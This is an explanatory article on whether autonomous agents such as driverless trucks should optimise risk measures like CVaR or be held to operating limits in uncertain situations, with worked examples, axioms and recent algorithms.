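# Should Autonomous Agents Optimise a Risk Measure or Stay Out of High-Uncertainty Situations?

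## Two ways to handle outcomes an agent cannot predict

An autonomous agent is a system, such as a self-driving vehicle, that chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Such agents sometimes face situations in which the outcome depends on chance, so even a very experienced agent can know only the odds. Designers can let the agent weigh those odds and act, or keep it out of such situations.

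A driverless truck approaches a junction where it has to give way, and parked vehicles at the corner hide the crossing traffic. A car may be about to come out from behind them, and at full speed the truck could not brake in time. From a million more recorded approaches to similar junctions, the truck could learn how often a car appears, but not whether one is there now. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) simulated a truck at such a junction in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* and tested both ways of handling this uncertainty.

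One approach is to estimate how likely each outcome of an action is and apply a risk measure, a rule that turns the distribution of outcomes into one number. The agent then takes the action with the best number. A cautious risk measure gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so the truck may well slow down at the corner because that action scored best.

The other answer is to treat the situation as off limits. The designers set an operating limit, a rule that stops the agent from acting on its own judgement in a defined set of situations. When the limit applies, a fallback takes over. The truck stops at the line, or a simpler backup policy or a person drives it. The designers can list the situations in advance ("no junctions with a blocked view") or have the limit apply whenever the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman,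 2021), a survey of the field, describes a similar rule, avoiding a particular region of operation, as a common safety specification.

Both approaches can make a truck stop at the line. Under a risk measure, the truck would be allowed to cross if the benefit were large enough to outweigh the danger, whereas an operating limit, once it applies, rules out crossing regardless of the benefit.

### Agents, policies and returns

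Hoel and colleagues trained their truck by reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Its terms let us state both answers exactly.

At every moment the agent is in some *state*. For the simulated truck, the state consists of the positions, speeds and headings of the truck and the vehicles around it, though the truck can observe only the vehicles that are not hidden from view. The agent then picks an *action*, which for the truck is "stop", "cruise" or "go". The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. After each action the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designers use to express what they want. The truck gets 10 for making it across, −10 for a collision, −10 for coming too close to another vehicle and 0 at every other step.

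The *return* is the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards usually discounted. In symbols,

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Hoel and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of one second. A successful crossing ten seconds away is therefore worth about 6 to the truck now, and one twenty seconds away about 3.6. That is how waiting comes to cost the truck something, although no reward mentions time.

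The same truck can choose "go" twice in the same state, then get across one time and crash the other. So an action has a *return distribution*, the probabilities of all the returns that could follow it, rather than a single return. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only the average of this distribution and picks the action with the highest average, which makes the agent *risk-neutral*. A newer branch, distributional reinforcement learning, estimates the whole distribution.

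An example with invented numbers shows what the average leaves out. Suppose the truck can approach the corner slowly or continue at full speed.

| Action | Possible returns | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creep | 3.5 every time | 3.5 | 0 |
| Full speed | 5 with probability 0.9; −10 with probability 0.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between creeping and full speed. If the payoff of a clean fast crossing rises from 5 to 5.1, it prefers full speed, even though one crossing in ten ends in a crash. Such an agent considers only the mean outcome, which Wang and Chapman call a key limitation of the risk-neutral approach. They put worst-case planning at the opposite extreme. It judges an action by the most harmful outcome it could have, so a worst-case truck creeps however rare hidden cars are. Most risk measures of practical interest fall between these extremes.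 A measure that averages the worst tenth of outcomes, for instance, scores creeping at 3.5 and full speed at −10. An operating limit on the spread of returns could also rule out full speed, if full speed's standard deviation of 4.5 is more than the designers allow.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

An agent can be unsure of an outcome because the situation involves chance (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because the agent lacks knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

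The hidden car is the aleatoric case. For the epistemic case, Hoel and colleagues trained their agent among cars that drove at up to 15 metres per second, then raised the top speed in steps to 25. They started the truck close to the junction, where it had a clear view. The truck can see the fast car but has no experience of how soon a car at that speed arrives. Training with faster traffic would supply that experience, but no amount of training would let the truck see a hidden car. Lockwood and Si (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a close parallel from the strategy game StarCraft II, where a "fog of war" conceals parts of the map however long an agent trains.

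A probability alone does not show whether an outcome is uncertain because of chance or because of ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put fifty-fifty on both, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements et al., 2019) points out a similar problem with learned return distributions, whose spread is a fair guide to chance in familiar situations but mixes chance with ignorance in unfamiliar ones. An agent that applies a risk measure in an unfamiliar situation is therefore relying on probabilities it does not really know.

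The boundary between the two kinds is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, made it depend on the modeller: uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that changing the set-up can move the boundary. Two classes of objects may overlap when a learner measures one feature but separate cleanly when it also measures a second. The "irreducible" uncertainty then disappears, although the richer description takes more data to learn. Similarly, a camera on a lamp post would remove the truck's uncertainty about the hidden car by making the car part of the observed state. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) treats uncertainty as reducible only with respect to a stated resource. If that resource is further driving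 with the truck's existing sensors, the uncertainty about the hidden car is aleatoric.

More data can fail to reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where this happens. Someone tosses a coin once and covers it. A learner sees examples only from region 0, where every label is a fresh coin toss unrelated to the covered coin. It must predict a label in region 1, where the label always matches the covered coin. However many examples it sees from region 0, the learner is still at fifty-fifty, with one full bit of uncertainty. A single example from region 1 removes all of it. The usual mathematical measure of epistemic uncertainty, how much the covered coin would reveal about the label, classes that whole bit as epistemic, but the usual definition, the part that vanishes with more training data, does not.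 Young proves that no classification can satisfy both, and splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere reduces.

If training traffic never exceeds 15 metres per second, another million episodes of it will teach the truck very little about a car doing 25. The truck's uncertainty about the fast car can therefore look aleatoric, but it comes from a gap in the training data. Uncertainty that more data fails to reduce is aleatoric only if it also comes from chance. Designers who mistake such a gap for chance may accept a risk that collecting different data would have removed.

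Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more sceptical of the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. They argue that researchers use the two words for several distinct quantities, including how uncertain a prediction is, how accurate it is and how much the data vary. They instead define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from the action it believes is best, where a loss function states how bad each action is under each outcome. This quantity is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy under another common loss. Two agents with the same beliefs but different loss functions should therefore measure their uncertainty differently. An operating limit on "high uncertainty" thus already contains a judgement about which errors are worse, even if its designers did not make that judgement deliberately.

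The two cars still differ, but whether a situation is aleatoric depends on the agent, including its sensors and how it gets data.

### Why chance forces the choice

When the uncertainty comes from ignorance, the operator can keep the truck away from fast traffic, collect data on such traffic, retrain the truck and then lift the restriction. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how chance differs. An agent that fully understands its world can avoid every purely epistemic danger, such as an obstacle that never moves, but some of its actions can still backfire where chance plays a part. Lockwood and Si note that repeatedly sending an agent back to a region where all the uncertainty is chance is an ineffective way to train it, since the agent already knows what there is to know.

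An operating limit is therefore temporary for the fast car, but for the hidden car it lasts until somebody changes the sensors, the road or the job. Later versions of the truck will still stop at the same corner, and this recurring delay is the main reason to look for something better than a limit. But a truck that instead accepts a small chance of a crash at one blind corner accepts it again at the next, and more driving experience will not bring that chance to zero.

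Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common Bayesian argument that the source of the uncertainty makes no difference, because an agent that must decide now should act on its overall probabilities. The argument is hard to fault under that condition, but they reply that agents can often refuse or delay a decision, or act to find out more. The truck can stop at the line. It can also creep forward until it can see past the parked vehicles, which takes a few seconds and removes an uncertainty that no training would have removed. Either approach allows creeping, as an action that scores well on a risk measure or as part of a fallback. When looking takes too long or shows too little, the agent has to accept the gamble or avoid it.

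Which approach is better depends partly on factors outside the return distribution. One is explainability, or how well people can find out why an agent rated an action as it did. Hoel and colleagues describe learned driving agents as typically black boxes that output a decision without indicating how confident they are in it. A closely related factor is trust, or how much evidence people should demand before they let an agent take chances, particularly with the safety of others. According to *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021), uncertainty and risk in medicine, car-making and aerospace often make it hard to turn a policy that appears optimal into one people can use.

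The answer also depends on the *deployment configuration*, which covers the agent's fallback, its supervisors, the time they have to react, the number of copies running and who bears the harm. Hoel and colleagues note that their uncertainty limit works only where designers can define a backup policy. A truck that has not yet reached the junction has one, because it can stop. In many of the Atari games that researchers use to test learning agents, it is hard to say what a safe backup would be.

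## Acting optimally under a risk measure

How cautious a truck is under a risk measure depends on the formula that turns each return distribution into a score.

Suppose the truck at the blocked corner has two options, again with invented numbers. "Go" returns 10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 a hidden car pulls out and it returns −10. "Slow" returns 7 every time. The averages are 8 and 7, so a risk-neutral truck chooses "Go".

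### The common measures

*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) gives formulas for four common measures of a random return $R$. The table applies these measures and a fifth, the worst case, to the truck. "Slow" scores 7 under all five because its return never varies.

| Measure | Formula | Score of "go" | The truck slows down if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | $E[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$ | $8 - 36\lambda$ | $\lambda > 1/36$ |
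| Entropic risk | $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln E[e^{-\lambda R}]$ | about $8 - 18\lambda$ for small $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ is above about 0.044 |
| Value-at-risk (VaR) | the smallest $x$ with $P(R \le x) \ge \alpha$ | −10 for $\alpha \le 0.1$, otherwise 10 | $\alpha \le 0.1$ |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$ | −10 for $\alpha \le 0.1$, otherwise $10 - 2/\alpha$ | $\alpha < 2/3$ |
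| Worst case | the lowest possible return | −10 | always |

Mean-variance subtracts a penalty for spread, and the designers set its size with $\lambda$. It penalises better-than-expected outcomes as much as worse-than-expected ones. Wang and Chapman consider it unsuitable for flood management for this reason, since water above the expected level does far more harm than water below it.

Entropic risk uses the whole distribution of returns and gives bad returns exponentially more weight. For small $\lambda$, it is close to the average return minus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. Its weakness is that $\lambda$ has no plain meaning, so a designer can't read 0.044 as a share of trips or a number of crashes.

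VaR is a quantile, the return that the agent falls to or below with probability α. It does not measure how far returns can fall below that point. At α = 0.2, "go" has a VaR of 10, and this would not change if a crash returned minus ten million.

CVaR averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.5, the worst half of "go" includes all the crashes (probability 0.1) and enough clean crossings to fill the remaining 0.4, so the score is (0.1 × −10 + 0.4 × 10) / 0.5 = 6. This is below 7, so the truck slows down. CVaR does not depend on how good the outcomes above the α-quantile are. At α = 0.1, for example, "go" scores −10 whether a clean crossing returns 10 or 1,000.

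CVaR can also be defined as the ordinary average after an imaginary opponent has shifted probability towards the bad outcomes, multiplying the probability of each by at most 1/α. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) calls this the dual formulation. At α = 2/3, the opponent can raise the chance of a crash from 10% to 15%, which lowers the average of "go" to exactly 7. A CVaR agent therefore has some protection if it underestimates the probability of a bad outcome, but none if it sets that probability to zero, because multiplying zero by 1/α still gives zero.

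A worst-case risk measure ignores how likely each possible outcome is. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

Farhi proposes maximising the probability that the return exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5, the truck slows down, because "slow" always returns more than 5. With a threshold of 8, the truck goes. Like VaR, this objective does not account for how far a bad return falls short.

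Designers could also keep the ordinary average and increase the crash penalty. Once the penalty exceeds 20, a risk-neutral truck slows down too. If the designers think a crash is worse than −10, the reward should reflect that whichever measure they use. But Majumdar and Pavone warn that tuning penalties to get cautious behaviour soon becomes "cost function hacking", and Hoel and colleagues point out that rewards of very different sizes cause numerical problems that can disrupt training.

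### Axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone ask which properties a sensible risk measure should have. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit money before the robot may operate. The robot will incur a random monetary cost $Z$, and the risk $\rho(Z)$ is the deposit that would satisfy the agency that the owner can cover it. Costs are returns with the sign reversed, so here a higher number is worse. They propose six axioms, most of them borrowed from finance.

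| Axiom | Condition | In words | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$ | A robot that costs at least as much whatever happens needs at least as large a deposit | mean-variance |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$ | A certain extra cost of 100 adds 100 to the deposit | none |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\beta Z) = \beta\rho(Z)$ for $\beta \ge 0$ | Changing the currency changes the deposit only by the exchange rate | mean-variance, entropic risk |
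| Subadditivity | $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$ | Two robots together need no more than their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly | mean-variance, entropic risk, VaR |
| Comonotone additivity | $\rho(Z + Z') = \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$ if the costs rise and fall together | Two robots that always fail together earn no discount | mean-variance, entropic risk |
| Law invariance | $\rho(Z) = \rho(Z')$ if the distributions are the same | Only the costs and their probabilities matter, not which event causes which cost | none |

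The average, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. Majumdar and Pavone say mean-variance satisfies only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant leaves the variance unchanged.

The failure of monotonicity is the most damaging. With $\lambda = 0.2$, raising the truck's return for a clean crossing from 10 to 30 makes "go" better or equal in every outcome, but lowers its mean-variance score from 0.8 to −2.8 because the extra reward widens the spread. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example in which a robot rejects a controller that never performs worse than the alternative and sometimes performs better. Penalising only deviations on the bad side of the average restores monotonicity, but the resulting measure, the semideviation, still fails comonotone additivity.

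VaR fails only subadditivity, but the consequences can be serious. At α = 0.15, a single truck that chooses "go" scores 10 because it crashes less than 15% of the time. Two independent trucks have a 19% chance of at least one crash, so their joint score is 0 instead of 20. Majumdar and Pavone also describe a robot that uses VaR to choose between two controllers and picks the one that saves 0.01 in a common outcome but incurs a cost of ten billion in an outcome with probability 0.2. Banking regulators had similar worries, and in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

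The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels of α. A designer could give half the weight to the plain average and half to the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. "Go" would then score (8 − 10) / 2 = −1.

Monotonicity is hard for a designer to give up, but Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that the two axioms about combining costs suit low-level control, where a humanoid robot can't treat keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze on target as separate tasks. Law invariance also makes the choice of cost function very important. If one action endangers the truck and another endangers a pedestrian, the measure treats them differently only if the designers have assigned the two harms different costs. The axioms also don't determine α. The truck goes at α = 0.7 and slows down at α = 0.6, and the measure satisfies every axiom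 at both values. Majumdar and Pavone suggest inferring the measure from the choices people make in the same kind of task.

### How an agent learns the distribution

So far we have assumed that the truck knows its odds. In practice it has to learn them, and Hoel and colleagues used implicit quantile networks, a method Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018. The neural network takes a state $s$, an action $a$ and a fraction $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and outputs $Z_\tau(s,a)$, an estimate of the $\tau$-quantile of the return. For "go", a perfectly trained network outputs −10 for any $\tau$ up to 0.1 and 10 for any $\tau$ above that.

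Learning and choosing go as follows.

1. The agent drives in the simulator and stores each step: the state, the action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Now and then it takes a random action, so that it keeps trying alternatives.
2. It draws a batch of stored steps and, for each, several random values of τ and τ′ between 0 and 1.
3. It compares its old estimate with a newer one that includes the reward it actually received. The difference is $\delta = r + \gamma Z_{\tau'}(s', a') - Z_\tau(s, a)$, where $a'$ is the action its policy would take next.
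4. It adjusts the network to reduce these errors, but it weights them unevenly. An estimate that was too low gets weight τ and one that was too high gets weight 1 − τ. For τ = 0.1, being too high therefore counts nine times as much as being too low. The estimate settles where about nine in ten of the newer values lie above it, which is the 0.1-quantile.
5. To choose an action, it draws values of τ between 0 and α only, averages the network's outputs for each action and takes the action with the highest average. That average is an estimate of the CVaR.

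With α = 0.5, about a fifth of the draws for "go" fall below 0.1 and give −10, while the rest give 10. The average is about 6, so the truck slows down. With α = 1, the draws cover the whole distribution, so the agent is risk-neutral again.

Step 4 separates this method from ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats errors in both directions alike and so learns the average. The extra detail takes more computing time. On a standard desktop computer, Hoel and colleagues trained an ordinary agent in 12 hours and the quantile agent in 24.

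### When the best plan changes halfway

A corner is only one part of a trip, and CVaR is awkward to apply to decisions with several steps. Suppose parked vehicles block the view on half of all trips. On the other half, the view is clear and the truck gets 10 for certain. The truck uses α = 0.5 and makes its plan before setting out.

If the truck plans to go at a blocked corner, the whole trip returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, and the worst half of trips averages 8. If it plans to slow down there, half the trips return 7 and half return 10, so the worst half averages 7. The truck therefore plans to go. When it reaches the corner and finds the view blocked, it applies the same α = 0.5 to the rest of the trip. "Go" now scores 6 and "slow" scores 7, so it abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for a blocked view.

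This is because, seen from the start, the blocked trips are the worst half of all trips. The CVaR of the whole trip therefore averages over every outcome at the blocked corner, good and bad, which amounts to being risk-neutral there. Once the truck has arrived at the blocked corner, CVaR with α = 0.5 averages over only the worst half of those outcomes.

Economists and control theorists call this *time inconsistency*. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1 in which one plan scores 0.7 and another 0 at the start, but halfway through the first scores −2 and the second still scores 0. The paper compares three ways of using CVaR over time.

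A *fixed* agent applies the same α afresh in every state, as the quantile agent above does, and so it may drop its own plans. A *precommitted* agent scores the whole trip once, from the start, and keeps to the result. To do so it has to change α along the way, in our example from 0.5 at the start to 1 at the blocked corner. This is *static* CVaR. A *nested* agent works backwards and applies the measure at every step to the scores of the step after it:

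$$\rho(R) = r_0 + \rho_0\big(r_1 + \rho_1(r_2 + \dots)\big).$$

At the blocked corner, the nested truck scores "go" at 6 and "slow" at 7. It uses the 7 as that corner's score when planning from the start, where the possible scores are 7 and 10, and the worst half of those is 7. So it plans to slow down and keeps to that plan. But nested scores are hard to interpret. The plan to go has a nested score of 6, although the worst half of its trips averages 8. In this case, 6 is the average of the worst quarter of trips, because the truck has taken the worst half twice.

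Over more steps, this compounding can become extreme. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a nested agent with α = 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 that has about one chance in ten thousand of happening. Reaching the loss of 5 requires a series of one-in-ten outcomes. At each step, the agent considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, which is the branch leading to that loss, so it treats the loss as certain.

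Gagne and Dayan also test the three agents in a small grid. Leaving on the right gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left a penalty of 2, and falling off the bottom a penalty of 15. Any move may slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. With α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even along the bottom row. The fixed agent starts out to the right but turns back once it has slipped, and the nested agent heads left from the start. All three agents use CVaR at the same nominal level, so knowing that an agent uses CVaR at 0.18 is not enough to predict how it will behave.

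Researchers disagree about whether to prefer nested or static measures. Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested measures. They argue that a robot's decision should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen, and that static scoring can make a plan unacceptable at the start even though it would be acceptable in every possible next state. They concede that nested scores are harder to interpret. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, favour static CVaR because it measures the bad tail of the total return, which is what people usually mean by risk.

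The static truck goes at the blocked corner instead of slowing down because it meets such corners on only half its trips. A truck with the same α that met one on every trip would slow down at the same corner, with the same chance of a hidden car. That difference seems hard to justify to someone in the hidden car. The nested truck slows down in both cases, but it becomes more cautious as the number of steps grows.

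### Why static CVaR is hard to compute

Dynamic programming is the usual way to solve a problem with many steps. The agent starts at the end, works out the best value of each final state, and uses those values to find the best action one step earlier. This works for averages because the average outcome from any state is the average of the outcomes expected from each possible next state, weighted by how likely that state is. It also works for nested risk measures because they are defined one step at a time.

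It fails for static CVaR because the worst half of the trip's outcomes is not made up of the worst half from each next state. In the example, it can consist of everything that happens at blocked corners and nothing that happens at clear ones. The best action at a corner therefore depends on how the truck got there and what else might have happened, which the current state does not include. Muni and colleagues cite Lim and Malik's 2022 finding that the usual risk-sensitive versions of distributional reinforcement learning optimise neither static nor nested risk. The agent in the five steps above can still drive more cautiously than a risk-neutral one, but it is not optimal for either kind of risk.

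In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott found a way round the problem, using another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_b \Big( b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha} E\big[\max(b - R, 0)\big] \Big).$$

Here $b$ is a target return and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise this average, which dynamic programming can do if the state includes how much return the agent still needs. The agent then tries different targets and keeps the best one.

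Suppose the target is 10 and the truck is at a blocked corner. If it goes, it falls short by 20 one time in ten, an average shortfall of 2. If it slows down, it always falls short by 3, so it goes. Half of trips have a blocked corner, so the average shortfall over all trips is 1 and the formula gives 10 − 1/0.5 = 8. With a target of 7, the truck would slow down and the formula would give 7. The target of 10 is the best, and it reproduces the static plan.

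Tracking the amount still needed makes the problem much larger, because that amount can take any value. In a stormwater system simulated by Wang and Chapman, entropic risk took 10 minutes to optimise and CVaR took 136 hours on the same 30 processor cores, though they had not written the code for speed.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current α instead of the amount still needed. Since α stays between 0 and 1, a computer can cover it with a modest grid, and many later methods built on the idea. In 2023 Hau and colleagues found problems for which the 2015 method returns the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand traced the error to the method's step-by-step calculation of a policy's value, which can give a higher value than the policy's true CVaR. They also proved that for some problems no single policy that tracks α is optimal for every starting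 α, and they advise training a separate policy for each level of risk. Gagne and Dayan computed their precommitted agent with the 2015 method, so the agent's path may not be exactly optimal.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) go back to the running total in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They call it the "stock" and update it after each reward as $c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_{t+1})/\gamma$. Their method computes whole return distributions for each pair of state and stock, then searches a grid of starting stocks. They prove that it can come as close to the best static CVaR as the designer likes, but the designer must still work out how wide the grid has to be in each case.

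Muni and colleagues deal with two other weaknesses of the 2011 method. One is that the agent gets no feedback until the end of the trip, which makes learning slow. The other is that the method is only sure to converge if it starts from a special class of functions. Among bounded functions, the natural ones for a computer to search, its equation has a single solution, which is zero everywhere and tells the agent nothing. Muni and colleagues instead reward each step by how much it reduces the shortfall:

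$$\tilde r = \max(b, 0) - \max(b - r, 0),$$

where $b$ is now the amount still needed. With 10 still needed, slowing down cuts the shortfall from 10 to 3 and earns 7, while a crash raises it to 20 and earns −10. Any return beyond the target earns nothing. They prove that the new equation has the right solution and that repeated updates reach it from any bounded starting point.

A single run also covers every α, because the designer can choose the starting target afterwards. This is consistent with Godbout and Durand's proof, which concerns policies that track α. Muni and colleagues tested their algorithms on a small grid in which a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. When α fell to about 0.5–0.6, the robot switched from a short route past the craters to a longer, safer one. They have not yet tried the method with neural networks, which a truck in traffic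 would need.

The running total is also useful when designers learn the reward from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, with the running total, ordinary backward calculation finds the best policy for static CVaR in this setting.

### Lowering α after training

Lowering α after training can make a risk-neutral quantile agent more cautious, because the network has learned the whole distribution and step 5 can average any part of it. Bernhard and colleagues did this in 2019 for a simulated car at an intersection and saw fewer collisions. Hoel and colleagues use a small decision problem to show why the method can fail.

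The agent starts in state 1, where it can leave with a return of 0 or continue to state 2. In state 2 it can take a gamble or a certain return of 1. A gamble that returns 5 with probability 0.7 and −5 with probability 0.3 fits the given thresholds. Its average return is 2, and its CVaR is 5 − 3/α for α ≥ 0.3.

A risk-neutral agent continues and gambles. An agent trained with α = 0.5 scores the gamble at −1, so in state 2 it would take the certain 1. It therefore continues from state 1 and always ends with 1.

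If we lower the risk-neutral agent's α to 0.5 without retraining, its learned distribution for "continue" in state 1 is still that of the gamble, because it gambled in state 2 during training. It scores "continue" at −1 and "leave" at 0, so it leaves and gets 0. If it had continued, it would have declined the gamble in state 2 and received a certain return of 1.

The shortcut does no harm when α is between 0.6 and 0.75, because "continue" still scores above 0 and the agent then takes the guaranteed 1. Below 0.6, the shortcut always makes the agent worse off. Hoel and colleagues conclude that a quantile agent needs retraining for each new α. Each training run takes 24 hours, so trying different levels of caution is slow.

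## Keeping an agent out of high-uncertainty situations

An operating limit has three parts. The *trigger* is what the system checks, such as visibility from the truck. The *boundary* is the value at which the limit starts to apply, such as visibility of less than 50 metres. The *fallback* is what the system does then, such as stopping the truck at the line. Designers must include a fallback because a moving truck has to do something when it reaches the limit.

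Limits differ mainly in what triggers them. The table applies four kinds of limit to the truck at the blocked corner, where "go" returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The boundaries are invented, and in each case the truck stops at the line if the limit is triggered.

| Limit | Trigger | Boundary | At the blocked corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Conditions that the designers listed in advance | No junctions with a blocked view | The truck stops |
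| Uncertainty threshold | The agent's estimate of how much its returns vary | Variance below 25 | The variance is 36, so the truck stops |
| Chance constraint | The probability of harm | At most a 1% chance of a crash | The chance is 10%, so the truck stops |
| Online threshold | Predicted harm | Tightens after bad outcomes and loosens after good ones | Depends on how recent crossings went |

### Conditions fixed in advance

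An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The definition in the 2018 edition of SAE J3016, an engineering standard for automated driving, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes that definition and defines a domain for automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off area and it parks itself.

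The analysis starts from a hazard, such as the car hitting a pedestrian it failed to detect. It traces the events that could lead to the hazard, then lists the conditions behind each event, including rain, fog, poor light and speed. It divides each condition into measurable bands. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the thickest fog band covers visibility below 60 metres.

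They then refine the boundaries by running simulations and fitting a decision tree to the results. A person still needs to check the learned rules. In certain light conditions, one rule puts all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain. Another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same light if there is little enough rain, so the two rules contradict each other at 60 km/h in dry weather.

People can read a fixed domain, and its limits do not depend on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty. A robotaxi company uses such a limit when it suspends service in a storm. But fixed domains are crude. A rule such as "no junctions with a blocked view" keeps the truck out of even a junction where a car appears only once a year, and such rules cover only dangers that somebody thought of.

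### Limits on spread and limits on harm

With an uncertainty threshold, nobody has to list the blocked corners. Hoel and colleagues let their trained truck take the action with the best average return, $a^*$, only if the returns of that action do not vary too much:

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} a^* & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}[Z(s,a^*)] < \sigma_a^2, \\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

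Here $Z(s,a^*)$ is the return distribution, $\sigma_a^2$ is the threshold and $\pi_{\text{backup}}$ is the fallback. The variance estimate is the spread of evenly spaced quantiles from the network. The threshold can apply in situations the designers never considered, but only if the network's variance estimate is good there.

A *chance constraint* instead caps the probability of harm:

$$\max_a E[R \mid a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \delta.$$

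The designers define harm, for instance as any collision, and choose $\delta$, which is 0.01 in the table. Planners often apply such a constraint by predicting a region that will contain the other road users with high probability, then finding a path that avoids it.

An uncertainty threshold therefore limits how much outcomes can vary, while a chance constraint limits the probability of harm. A crash that is sure to happen has zero variance, whereas a delay of unpredictable length can have a large variance and hurt nobody. However, a chance constraint shares a weakness with VaR, because it treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike unless the designers set a separate cap for each.

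### A boundary that moves with experience

A chance constraint is only as reliable as the predicted probabilities it uses. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proposes a limit that can work even with poor predictions, because it adjusts in response to the losses that actually occur.

The agent has a setting $\lambda$, and higher values allow bolder actions. In one version, the agent takes the most useful action whose predicted loss is at most $\lambda$, and falls back on a safe action if $\lambda$ drops to a level $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$. After each step it observes the actual loss $\ell_t$, a number between 0 and 1, and updates the setting:

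$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t).$$

The designers choose $\varepsilon$, the average loss they will tolerate, and $\eta$, the speed of adjustment. Suppose the truck's loss is 1 when it comes too close to another vehicle and 0 otherwise, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$. A step without a close call raises $\lambda$ by 0.005 and a close call lowers it by 0.095, so it takes 19 steps without a close call to return $\lambda$ to its value before one.

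Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss after $t$ steps is exactly $\varepsilon + (\lambda_1 - \lambda_{t+1})/(\eta t)$. The average can stay well above $\varepsilon$ only if $\lambda$ keeps falling. But once $\lambda$ is below $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$, the agent behaves safely, its losses drop and $\lambda$ stops falling. This gives the bound

$$\text{average loss} \le \varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t},$$

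where $K$ is the number of steps that safe behaviour needs to take effect, such as the time to brake. If $\lambda$ starts 1 above $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ and $K = 5$, the truck's average loss after 1,000 steps is at most 0.065. The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent.

The bound covers only the average loss, so it does not rule out a disaster at any particular step. The agent also has to suffer losses before it becomes more careful, so a truck would have to learn from close calls rather than crashes. Finally, the guarantee holds only if some fallback keeps the average loss at or below $\varepsilon$.

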